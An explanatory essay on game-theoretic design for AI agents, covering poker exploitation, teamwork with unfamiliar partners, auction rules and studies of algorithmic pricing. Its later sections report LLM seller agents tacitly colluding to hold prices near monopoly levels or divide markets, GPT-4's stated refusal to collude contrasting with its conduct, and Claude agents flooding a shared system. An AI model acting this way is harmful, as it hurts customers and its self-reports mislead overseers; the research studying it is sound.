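Neural networks can learn to recognise weak opponents without explicit statistical tests. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network first learns to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium strategy, and then to depart from equilibrium. It imitates a best response more closely when the training opponent is more exploitable.

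Caen and colleagues tested the agent in Leduc poker on 12 opponents it hadn't trained with. It gained an average of 0.106 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) a hand over equilibrium play, less than a quarter of what exact best responses would have gained. Most of this came from one opponent that raised far too often, against which it gained 0.821. Its average gain against the other 11 was 0.041. It did worse than equilibrium play against four opponents. Against one of these, which called too often, it did 0.171 a hand worse, apparently because it kept bluffing a player who rarely folded.

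Against equilibrium play, StratFormer did about 0.05 a hand worse than an equilibrium player, and Caen and colleagues take this as evidence that it remains nearly safe. The test can't establish that, because an exploitable strategy can also do well against equilibrium play. In matching pennies, for example, a player who always shows heads breaks even against an equilibrium strategy but loses every round to an opponent who notices. To measure safety, Caen and colleagues would have needed to compute a best response to StratFormer.

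The test opponents differ from the equilibrium strategy only in their action probabilities at points where it already randomises. Equilibrium play therefore gains nothing from their faults, and a player who risked only gifts would have had nothing to risk. This makes them a good test of exploitation, but results against them understate what equilibrium strategies earn against weak players in general.

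In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) used opponents that make more obvious mistakes, such as folding almost every hand. They gave an earlier type of poker program a transformer that reads the previous hands of the match, then trained it against strong versions of itself, older versions and deliberately weak players. To measure how much the history helped, they also tested the same program with the history hidden. The table gives average winnings per hand in Leduc and in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards, alongside the averages for equilibrium play and exact best responses.

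| Game and opponents | Equilibrium | AlphaExploitem, history hidden | AlphaExploitem | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, seen in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Against new opponents, AlphaExploitem did at least twice as well as equilibrium play when it could see its history and no better when it couldn't, so the improvement came from adapting during the match. But none of the test opponents adapted in return. One alternated between two styles every 50 hands, and the others never changed. Murgoci and colleagues didn't measure AlphaExploitem's exploitability, so the results don't show how it would do against an opponent who baited it.

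*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a language-model agent. At each decision, the model receives an equilibrium strategy's action probabilities and a belief about which style of opponent it is facing. It may also receive suggestions about what it overlooked in similar past situations. The model then decides whether to follow the equilibrium strategy or depart from it.

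Chen and colleagues tested SAGE against six styles of opponent in each of Leduc, Liar's Dice (where players bluff about hidden dice) and Goofspiel (where players simultaneously bid cards for prizes). The table shows the average payoff per game.

| Agent | Leduc | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 0.914 | 0.367 | 1.081 |
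| Model with equilibrium advice only | 0.953 | 0.394 | 1.411 |
| Model with opponent beliefs only | 0.928 | 0.200 | 2.050 |
| SAGE | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 |

SAGE benefited most from equilibrium advice in Leduc and Liar's Dice, and from beliefs about the opponent in Goofspiel. In Leduc, removing the advice lowered its payoff by 0.31, and removing the beliefs lowered it by 0.13. In Goofspiel, removing the advice lowered it by 0.33, and removing the beliefs lowered it by 0.97.

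SAGE did less well against more capable agents. In Leduc, it made a profit against only five of ten, and it lost 2.97 chips a game to the same kind of model given only equilibrium advice. Each match lasted 60 games, so luck had a large effect. For example, SAGE won 0.5 chips a game from the near-equilibrium program, although no strategy can have a long-run advantage that large over it when the players go first equally often. Still, the heavy loss suggests that exploiting simple styles doesn't prepare an agent for opponents without such obvious weaknesses.

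### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on one player's loss being the other's gain. In a general-sum game, Bob can depart from equilibrium in a way that hurts both players. Equilibria in two-player zero-sum games are also *interchangeable*, meaning that if Ann plays her part of one equilibrium and Bob plays his part of another, the result is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs. This fails in the concert game, where Ann may go to Bach and Bob to Stravinsky if they follow different equilibria, and both get nothing.

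An equilibrium strategy may not be the safest choice. In Chicken, Ann's mixed equilibrium strategy is to yield two-thirds of the time, which gives her an expected payoff of 14/3 if Bob plays his mixed equilibrium strategy too. If Bob always dares, her expected payoff is only 2/3 × 2 = 4/3. Always yielding would guarantee her at least 2. The strategy with the best worst case is called the *maximin strategy*. It is an equilibrium strategy in two-player zero-sum games, but often not in other games.

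A designer who wants a safe starting point in a general-sum game should therefore use the maximin strategy. Li and colleagues do this when they extend their analysis beyond matching pennies, mixing the maximin strategy with a best response to the agent's belief. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, likewise let the designer set how much the agent trusts a prediction and how much risk it may take. However, guaranteeing a minimum payoff can mean giving up a larger one. In the stag hunt, an agent that plays maximin always hunts hare, so it never gets the higher payoff from hunting stag with others.

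With three players, an equilibrium strategy can lose even when the game is zero-sum. Suppose Ann, Bob and Charles each show a coin, and anyone whose coin differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. The players are in equilibrium if they all show heads or tails at random with equal probability, and also if they all always show heads. Each player's expected payoff is 0 in both equilibria. But if Ann randomizes while Bob and Charles always show heads, she is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of a dollar a round.

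Bob and Charles don't need an agreement, since each is following an equilibrium strategy. If they do have one, Ann does worse, because they can secretly choose the same side at random each round, and then she loses a dollar on average whatever she does. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) finds a related problem in a real card game, where one player can shift profit between the other two without leaving equilibrium. Two allied players can use this to enrich each other when they play repeatedly.

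Jeary and Turrini describe the question of which strategy should count as optimal as open, even in very small zero-sum games with several players. Equilibrium methods can still work well in practice. In 2019, Pluribus, a program that learned mainly by playing copies of itself, beat professionals at six-player poker. Its success is evidence about poker as people play it, where open alliances are against the rules, and doesn't establish a guarantee for equilibrium strategies in games with several players.

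*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends restricted Nash responses to these games. It assumes that, with some probability, each opponent plays as the agent's model predicts, and otherwise plays a best response. This gives the agent a principled way to hedge, but the agent can still do poorly if the opponents settle on a different equilibrium or cooperate against it.

### Working with unfamiliar partners

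Hedging has another drawback when the players want to cooperate. Randomising protects Ann from an opponent who wants to predict her, but it also makes it harder for a partner to coordinate with her, because the partner needs to know what she will do. An agent that meets a new partner therefore has to learn what the partner is likely to do and make its own behaviour easy to predict.

In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues posed the research challenge of *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent joins a team without having planned or practised with its teammates. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) describe modelling others as a key requirement for effective collaboration when there is no agreed protocol. One method, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, gives the agent a list of possible partner types. The agent updates the probability of each type as it watches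 the partner, and plans to maximise expected utility. Li and colleagues note that, under some conditions, the agent's predictions eventually become correct, though it may not identify the right types, and that its initial beliefs can affect its performance for a long time.

An early experiment with the video game Overcooked showed that training for equilibrium isn't enough to make agents work well with people. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained agents with copies of themselves. The agents worked well together but much less well with people, because they had learned to rely on a partner who moved exactly as they would. The researchers then trained a network to imitate recorded human play and trained a new agent to work with this imitation. The new agent did better with real people, even though the imitation was crude.

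A game with ten levers shows why partners from separate training runs have trouble coordinating. Two players each pull one lever and earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay a dollar and the tenth pays 90 cents. Agents that train together usually settle on one of the dollar levers and earn a dollar every time. If two agents from separate training runs have each settled on a dollar lever, they match only one time in nine on average and earn about 11 cents, compared with the 90 cents they would earn if both chose the tenth lever.

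Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced this example in 2020 to explain *other-play*. They trained each agent as if its partner might have relabelled the game's interchangeable parts, so the agent couldn't rely on an arbitrary choice among the nine equal levers and learned to pull the tenth. They also applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only limited hints. Agents trained with other-play worked much better with separately trained partners, and with people, than agents trained in the usual way.

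Other-play selects an equilibrium that strangers can find independently, but the designer has to know which features are interchangeable. The designer can instead train an agent with a wide variety of partners. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained Overcooked agents with a population of artificial partners, including unskilled versions of those partners saved early in training. The resulting agents worked better with people than an agent trained with an imitation of human play. A human model is useful, but a sufficiently varied set of artificial partners can sometimes replace it.

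Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, requires both cooperation and competition. The players negotiate alliances and often break them. Agents that learn this game only by playing themselves may settle on conventions that human players don't follow. Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, therefore combined an equilibrium calculation with a model of human play. In its planning, the probability of each action *a* was roughly proportional to

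*h*(*a*) × exp[*u*(*a*)/λ],

where *h*(*a*) is how often people would choose the action, *u*(*a*) is its expected payoff and λ determines how closely the plan follows human habits. If people choose one action 80% of the time and another 20%, and the second is worth 1 more, setting λ to 1 raises the second action's probability from 20% to about 40%. Cicero calculated such strategies for all the players together, so each responded to the others while staying close to human behaviour. In 40 online games with people, it scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

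Cicero's success depended on many records of human games and a language model for negotiation, so it isn't a clean test of this formula. It does show that a designer can use a model of people to guide an equilibrium calculation rather than replace it.

In 2025, Tobias Gessler and colleagues argued in *OvercookedV2* that many failures in the original Overcooked tests occurred because agents hadn't experienced enough of the situations a new partner could create, and had little to do with conflicting conventions. The same year, Kunal Jha and colleagues trained agents with just one partner each but in a vast range of automatically generated kitchens. These agents cooperated with new partners in new kitchens, and did better with people than agents trained by competing methods. A designer may therefore be able to improve cooperation by varying the task as well as the partners.

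Biswas and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent result with people. They used nested training to prepare an Overcooked agent for partners who would also adapt. Their study with people was small, but it supports the idea that an agent should expect its partner to learn. Albrecht and Stone note that early modelling methods assumed fixed behaviour because changes are hard to track. That assumption is riskier for an agent that will work with the same people for weeks.

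### Choosing between them

A designer can start by comparing *G*, what the agent would gain over its safe strategy if its model is right, with *L*, what it would lose if the model is wrong. Responding to the model is worthwhile when *rG* is greater than (1 − *r*)*L*, where *r* is the probability that the model is right. In matching pennies, *G* is 0.2 and *L* is 1, so *r* has to be above 5/6. In Chicken, if Ann's model predicts that Bob will yield 90% of the time, daring is worth 6.3 and yielding 5.6, so *G* is 0.7. *L* is 2, so *r* has to be above about 74%.

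*r* is harder to estimate when the other players adapt. An opponent who notices that the agent is exploiting a habit will drop it, or may have shown the habit deliberately to mislead the agent, so past success is weaker evidence that the agent's model will remain right. A cooperative partner who adapts usually makes errors less harmful, because both players are trying to correct them. The table lists reasonable starting points for common cases.

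| Type of game | Data about the others | Cost of a wrong model | Do the others adapt? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Little or none | Any | Unknown | Equilibrium strategy |
| Two-player zero-sum | Plenty, from this opponent | Low | No | Best response to the model |
| Two-player zero-sum | Moderate | High | Possibly | Restricted response within a fixed limit on exploitability |
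| Two-player zero-sum | Plenty, but possibly bait | Unacceptable | Yes | Equilibrium strategy, risking only what the opponent has given away |
| General-sum, two players | Little or none | High | Unknown | Maximin strategy |
| General-sum, two players | Good | Moderate | Yes | Plan over several rounds with a model that includes their learning, and limit the worst case |
| Competitive, three or more players | Moderate | High | Yes | Equilibrium strategy as a starting point, with checks for alliances and adjustments to how the others play |
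| Cooperative, unfamiliar partner | Good data about similar partners, little about this one | Low to moderate | Usually | Train with human models or varied partners, then update on this partner's behaviour |
| Cooperative, shared designer or known convention | Reliable knowledge of the convention | Low | No need | The equilibrium that the convention specifies |

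## What does each approach imply for the rules under which autonomous agents meet?

The operator of an auction site, marketplace or communication protocol can change the rules of the game but usually has no control over the agents that join it, while the designer of a single agent has to take the rules as given. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that participants pursuing their own aims still produce the outcome the operator wants.

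A designer must make assumptions about how participants will behave. The most cautious option is to give each participant a *dominant strategy*, which is at least as good as any alternative no matter what the others do. Both approaches then lead to the same choice, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

Otherwise, the designer can rely on a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*. Each participant has private information, such as what an item is worth to her, and they all have a common prior about it. Each participant's strategy is a best response to the others', given what she knows. A rule that relies on this equilibrium works as planned only if the participants really share that prior and expect one another to play the equilibrium.

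### Two auctions

Ann and Bob submit sealed bids for one item. Each knows only their own value for it, and each value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In a *second-price auction*, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. If Ann's value is 0.8, she should bid 0.8. Bidding 0.7 would change the result only if Bob bid between 0.7 and 0.8, and she would then lose an item she could have bought for less than 0.8. Bidding 0.9 would change the result only if Bob bid between 0.8 and 0.9, and she would then pay more than the item is worth to her.

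In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays her own bid. Ann makes no profit if she bids 0.8, so she should bid less, and how much less depends on Bob. Suppose he always bids half of his value. A bid of *b* up to 0.5 then wins with probability 2*b*, and Ann's expected payoff is

2*b*(0.8 − *b*),

which is highest at *b* = 0.4. The same calculation gives half of any other value, so it is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for both to bid half. Ann's expected payoff is 0.32, exactly what she would expect from the second-price auction, and the seller's average revenue is 1/3 in both.

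But if Ann is sure that Bob will bid 0.5, a bid of 0.4 would lose, so she should bid just above 0.5. A bid of 0.51 would earn her 0.29. The auctioneer can't predict this bid without knowing what she believes, and the item may not go to the person who values it most. If Bob's value is 0.9 and he makes the equilibrium bid of 0.45, Ann wins even though he values the item more.

Equilibrium alone isn't enough to recommend honest bidding in the second-price auction, because the auction has other equilibria. In one, Bob always bids 1 and Ann always bids 0, since she could win only by paying at least 1. Honest bidding is the better prediction because neither bidder's choice depends on what they expect the other to bid.

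### What it costs to do without beliefs

The economist Robert Wilson complained in 1987 that game theory relied too heavily on common knowledge of details such as the probabilities of other people's values. He thought theorists would have to weaken this assumption to make their work useful in practice. Researchers in *robust mechanism design* try to do so by looking for rules that work whatever the participants believe about one another.

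In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris show that in many settings, a goal can be achieved under all possible beliefs only if it can be achieved by rules that make honesty each participant's best choice, even after she learns everyone else's private information, as long as the others are honest too. When each participant's value depends only on her own information, this means honesty is a dominant strategy. The requirement for such rules holds if the designer wants one definite outcome in each case or can set payments without restriction. It can fail if, for example, the payments have to balance.

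Robust rules can miss some gains from trade. Suppose Bob owns an item that Ann might buy, and their values are again equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If they traded whenever Ann valued the item more, the average gain would be 1/6. Now suppose the operator fixes the price at 1/2 and asks each of them whether they accept. Answering honestly is a dominant strategy, but they miss every worthwhile trade in which both values are on the same side of 1/2. The average gain is then 1/8, or 75% of what is possible.

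The operator could instead let Ann and Bob each name a price and have them trade at the midpoint if Ann offers at least what Bob asks. In one equilibrium of this game, they trade whenever Ann's value exceeds Bob's by at least 1/4. The average gain is 9/64, or 84% of the maximum. But this requires that the agents have the right beliefs and play this equilibrium. In another equilibrium, Ann always offers 0, Bob always asks for 1, and they never trade.

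The operator could also make honesty a dominant strategy and get every worthwhile trade by charging Ann the price Bob named and paying Bob the price Ann named. It would then lose money on every trade, with an average subsidy of 1/6. An operator who can't afford this has to choose between losing some trades and depending on beliefs.

### Agents still have to find the dominant strategy

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four language models in second-price auctions with three bidders, whose values ranged from $0 to $49. In one version, the models submitted sealed bids. In the other, the price rose in steps and each bidder chose whether to stay or leave. The last bidder remaining won and paid the price at which the last rival dropped out. The table shows the average difference between a model's bid and its value, in dollars.

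| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The models bid too little, whereas people in similar experiments tend to bid too much. Both versions have the same dominant strategy, but it is easier to recognise when the price rises. While the price is below Ann's value, leaving gives her nothing, and staying until it reaches her value can't make her lose money. Economists call such a rule *obviously strategy-proof*, because the worst result of following the strategy is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. Sealed bids lack this property because an honest bid may win nothing while a lower one might win cheaply, so Ann has to compare the two for each bid Bob could make.

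Prompts that asked the models to form beliefs about their opponents made play worse overall, while prompts that laid out the possible payoffs roughly halved the models' errors. Modelling the other bidders can't improve a dominant strategy, but it gives an agent more chances to make mistakes. These are old or small models, and Zhu and colleagues point out that models that already bid almost honestly have little to gain from a simpler format. Rules that are obviously strategy-proof also don't exist for every problem. In school admissions, they exist only for some ways of ranking the applicants.

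### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Pricing is harder to design for, because the same sellers meet repeatedly and can react to each other's past prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers of similar products that each cost 1 to make. The equilibrium price would be about 1.47 if the sellers met only once, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

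The sellers were programs that used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. For each possible pair of prices in the previous round, a program kept a running estimate of how much each price it could charge next would earn in the long run. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no information about the market.

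Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose from the one-round equilibrium level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). This *profit gain* was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In their main setting, the gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

The researchers forced one program to lower its price for a single round to find out why neither undercut the other. If both had been charging 1.78, the second program cut its own price to about 1.54 in response. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

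The programs priced much more competitively when they couldn't punish each other. Without memory of past prices, they earned only slightly more than in the one-round equilibrium. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and most of that could be due to the limited set of prices available. These results are good evidence that the high prices were a strategy and not a failure to learn. In about half of the main sessions, each program's behaviour was an exact best response to the other's, and in the rest the programs lost very little by not playing one.

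However, the programs learned slowly. With typical settings, their behavior took about 850,000 rounds to stabilize, so it was doubtful that real firms would use them.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds and its own notes. The prompt told it to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or what kind of competitor it faced.

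The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. One included a reminder not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both prompts led to prices above the one-round equilibrium. Prices were higher with the first prompt, and profits were close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was 1.69.

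In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79. Each seller earned an average of 27.19 per round, compared with 22.29 in the one-round equilibrium and 33.75 under monopoly, so the profit gain was 43%. GPT-5.2 achieved about half the profit gain of the Q-learning programs, but in hundreds of rounds instead of hundreds of thousands.

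Avoiding a price war was part of the reason. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars, the agent raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A note in favour of undercutting lowered the price by about as much. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the agent also lost its other notes, but the opposite results show that the content of the new note mattered.

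Instructions are a poor way to control pricing agents built on language models. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should find it harder to sustain high prices. But when the prompt told the agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price hardly changed, and their notes mentioned price wars more often. Asking the model about its intentions doesn't help either. GPT-4 said it would not help a user collude with other sellers.

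*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) studied markets in which sellers choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. The sellers could also invest to lower their costs. In nine runs with two GPT-4 agents, average prices ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the equilibrium price, and prices sometimes exceeded 200%. (The abstract's "up to 200% above" should be "up to 200% of".) The agents invested almost as much as in equilibrium but sometimes produced only half as much.

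GPT-4 could find the equilibrium when its rival's behaviour led there. It did so in all three runs against each of two programs, one that always produced the equilibrium quantity and one that best responded to the previous round. When five GPT-4 sellers of different sizes competed, average prices were 12% to 32% above equilibrium. The four largest held back production, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its equilibrium quantity and earned more than twice its equilibrium profit.

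Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the agents restricted output deliberately. They note that if both sellers had switched to best responses at any point, the market would have reached equilibrium in about three rounds. This shows that the sellers could have reached equilibrium, but not why GPT-4 didn't. A stronger test would be to force one seller to produce more and see whether the other retaliates, as in the experiment with Q-learning. The agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) avoided competing in another way, by dividing up the markets when there were several goods to sell.

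### Why equilibrium gives so little guidance here

The one-round equilibrium misses these prices because it ignores what happens after a price cut. In the market that Fish and Calvano's teams both used, each seller earns 33.75 per round if both charge the monopoly price. A seller who cuts its price to about 1.66 earns 41.0 once. If its rival responds by charging 1.47 forever, the best it can then get is 22.29 per round. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

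33.75/(1 − δ) ≥ 41.0 + 22.29δ/(1 − δ),

where δ is the discount factor. This holds when δ is at least 0.39. The Q-learning programs used 0.95.

Too many other prices are also equilibria. At this discount factor, any shared price between 1.47 and 1.92 is an equilibrium of the repeated game, and so are many patterns in which the sellers charge different prices or take turns. When identical Q-learning programs in the same market settled on a common price, that price ranged from 1.62 to 1.97. The convergence theorems for repeated play don't narrow down the outcome, since they establish only that play will approach some equilibrium.

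The decision-theoretic approach can explain why a few words in a prompt changed the price. The words did not change the payoffs or, therefore, the equilibria, but they may have changed what an agent expected to happen if it cut its price. But to predict a price, an analyst would have to measure this expectation for each model and each prompt. A market operator can use equilibrium analysis to find out how bad a stable outcome could be, but needs experiments to learn which outcome is likely.

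### What a designer can do

A rule with a dominant strategy often helps even when agents meet repeatedly. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, with two Q-learning programs bidding for an item worth 1 to both. The programs learned to make the highest bid allowed in second-price auctions, but their average bid in first-price auctions was only 0.24. The winner of a first-price auction saves money by lowering its bid until it only just wins, while the winner of a second-price auction saves nothing by bidding less. The saving in first-price auctions helps both programs return to low bids after one of them tries a higher one.

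Theory alone wouldn't have predicted this difference, because repeated second-price auctions also have equilibria with low revenue, such as those in which bidders take turns winning. Honest bidding is dominant in a single auction, but not in a series where bidders can reward or punish one another.

The information an auctioneer gives out also matters. When the programs in the first-price auction could see the lowest bid that would have won, they learned to bid competitively. Google started giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions to the first-price format. Fish and colleagues gave their language-model bidders the same information, but it didn't reliably make them bid competitively. The average bidder kept 11.5% of the item's value as profit when the prompt stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, compared with 0.6% when the prompt stressed that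 higher bids win more often. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) adds that the major advertising platforms mostly use bidding systems that spread a budget over many auctions, which is a different problem from the one Q-learning solves. A rule that works for one type of agent may therefore fail for another.

When agents mainly want to coordinate, the operator can choose an equilibrium and publish it. The two copies of Llama that kept choosing the same option would have succeeded every time if a rule had assigned the first option to the agent with the lower registration number.

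A convention works only if the agents have no reason to break it. It wouldn't have stopped the Claude agents that flooded a shared system with requests, since each gained by sending more. The operator of such a system has to change the payoffs, for instance by charging for each request. In a market with competing sellers, a published convention can do harm. A recommended price would help the sellers settle on one of their many equilibria, at their customers' expense.

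Operators should also test their rules on mixed populations of agents. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the largest of their five sellers with a program that best responded to the previous round, prices moved closer to equilibrium. When they replaced the two largest sellers, which together had 60% of the market, prices were almost at equilibrium. An operator would have expected high prices after testing only copies of GPT-4, but competitive prices after testing GPT-4 only against best-responding programs.

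Deshpande and Jacobson suggest that regulators could require the largest firms to use best-responding programs. This would be difficult to carry out because the program they studied used the formula for its profits. Real firms have to estimate that formula, and a regulator would have to check their estimates. Mixing different agents doesn't by itself guarantee competition. When Fish and colleagues paired agents that had different prompts, both still charged more than the one-round equilibrium price.

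A useful test population would include different models and prompts, simple learning programs, and agents trying to exploit the rules. The operator could also force one agent to cut its price and watch how the others respond. The operator would have to repeat the tests when developers release new models, because agents using them may behave differently under the same rules.

### Proposals for markets of agents

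In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that people should design markets for AI agents instead of letting them emerge by accident. One of their main proposals is to give every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which the user's agent can spend on shared resources such as computing time or data access. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose *envy test* for a fair division requires that nobody prefer what someone else received. If everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, the division passes, because anyone who wanted another person's purchases could have bought them.

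Equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bidding, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, and people without agents would be left out. A fixed budget also makes an agent's best bid depend on its beliefs about other agents again. Bidding one's value in a second-price auction is a dominant strategy when unspent money has a fixed worth. If credits are useful only in later auctions, their worth depends on future prices, so an agent has to predict what the others will bid.

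The table shows how far the main proposals had progressed in September 2025.

| Proposal | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Common protocols, such as Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol | Let agents communicate and use tools | Released |
| Proof that an account belongs to a unique person | Stop one user from claiming many budgets | Existing systems include BrightID and Worldcoin |
| Auctions that use self-contained credits | Share resources over time | Early trials had positive results when agents planned ahead |
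| Agent Exchange, an auction platform | Match tasks with teams of agents | Preliminary framework |
| Signed credentials for an agent's track record | Help agents decide whom to trust | The credentials existed, but their use for agent reputations was a proposal |
| Equal budgets for all users' agents | Give users equal bargaining power | Proposal |
| A separate currency for agents | Keep crashes from spreading to the wider economy | Proposal |

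Anthropic's book exchange was a small real trial of agents trading from similar starting points, though without a currency.

Signed credentials would be especially useful to decision-theoretic agents, which need evidence about strangers to form sensible beliefs about them. But the operator should be careful about what the credentials reveal. Most of the models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments cooperated when they learned that the other player reasoned as they did, so a credential showing a seller's agent that its competitor runs on the same model might make both more willing to keep prices high.
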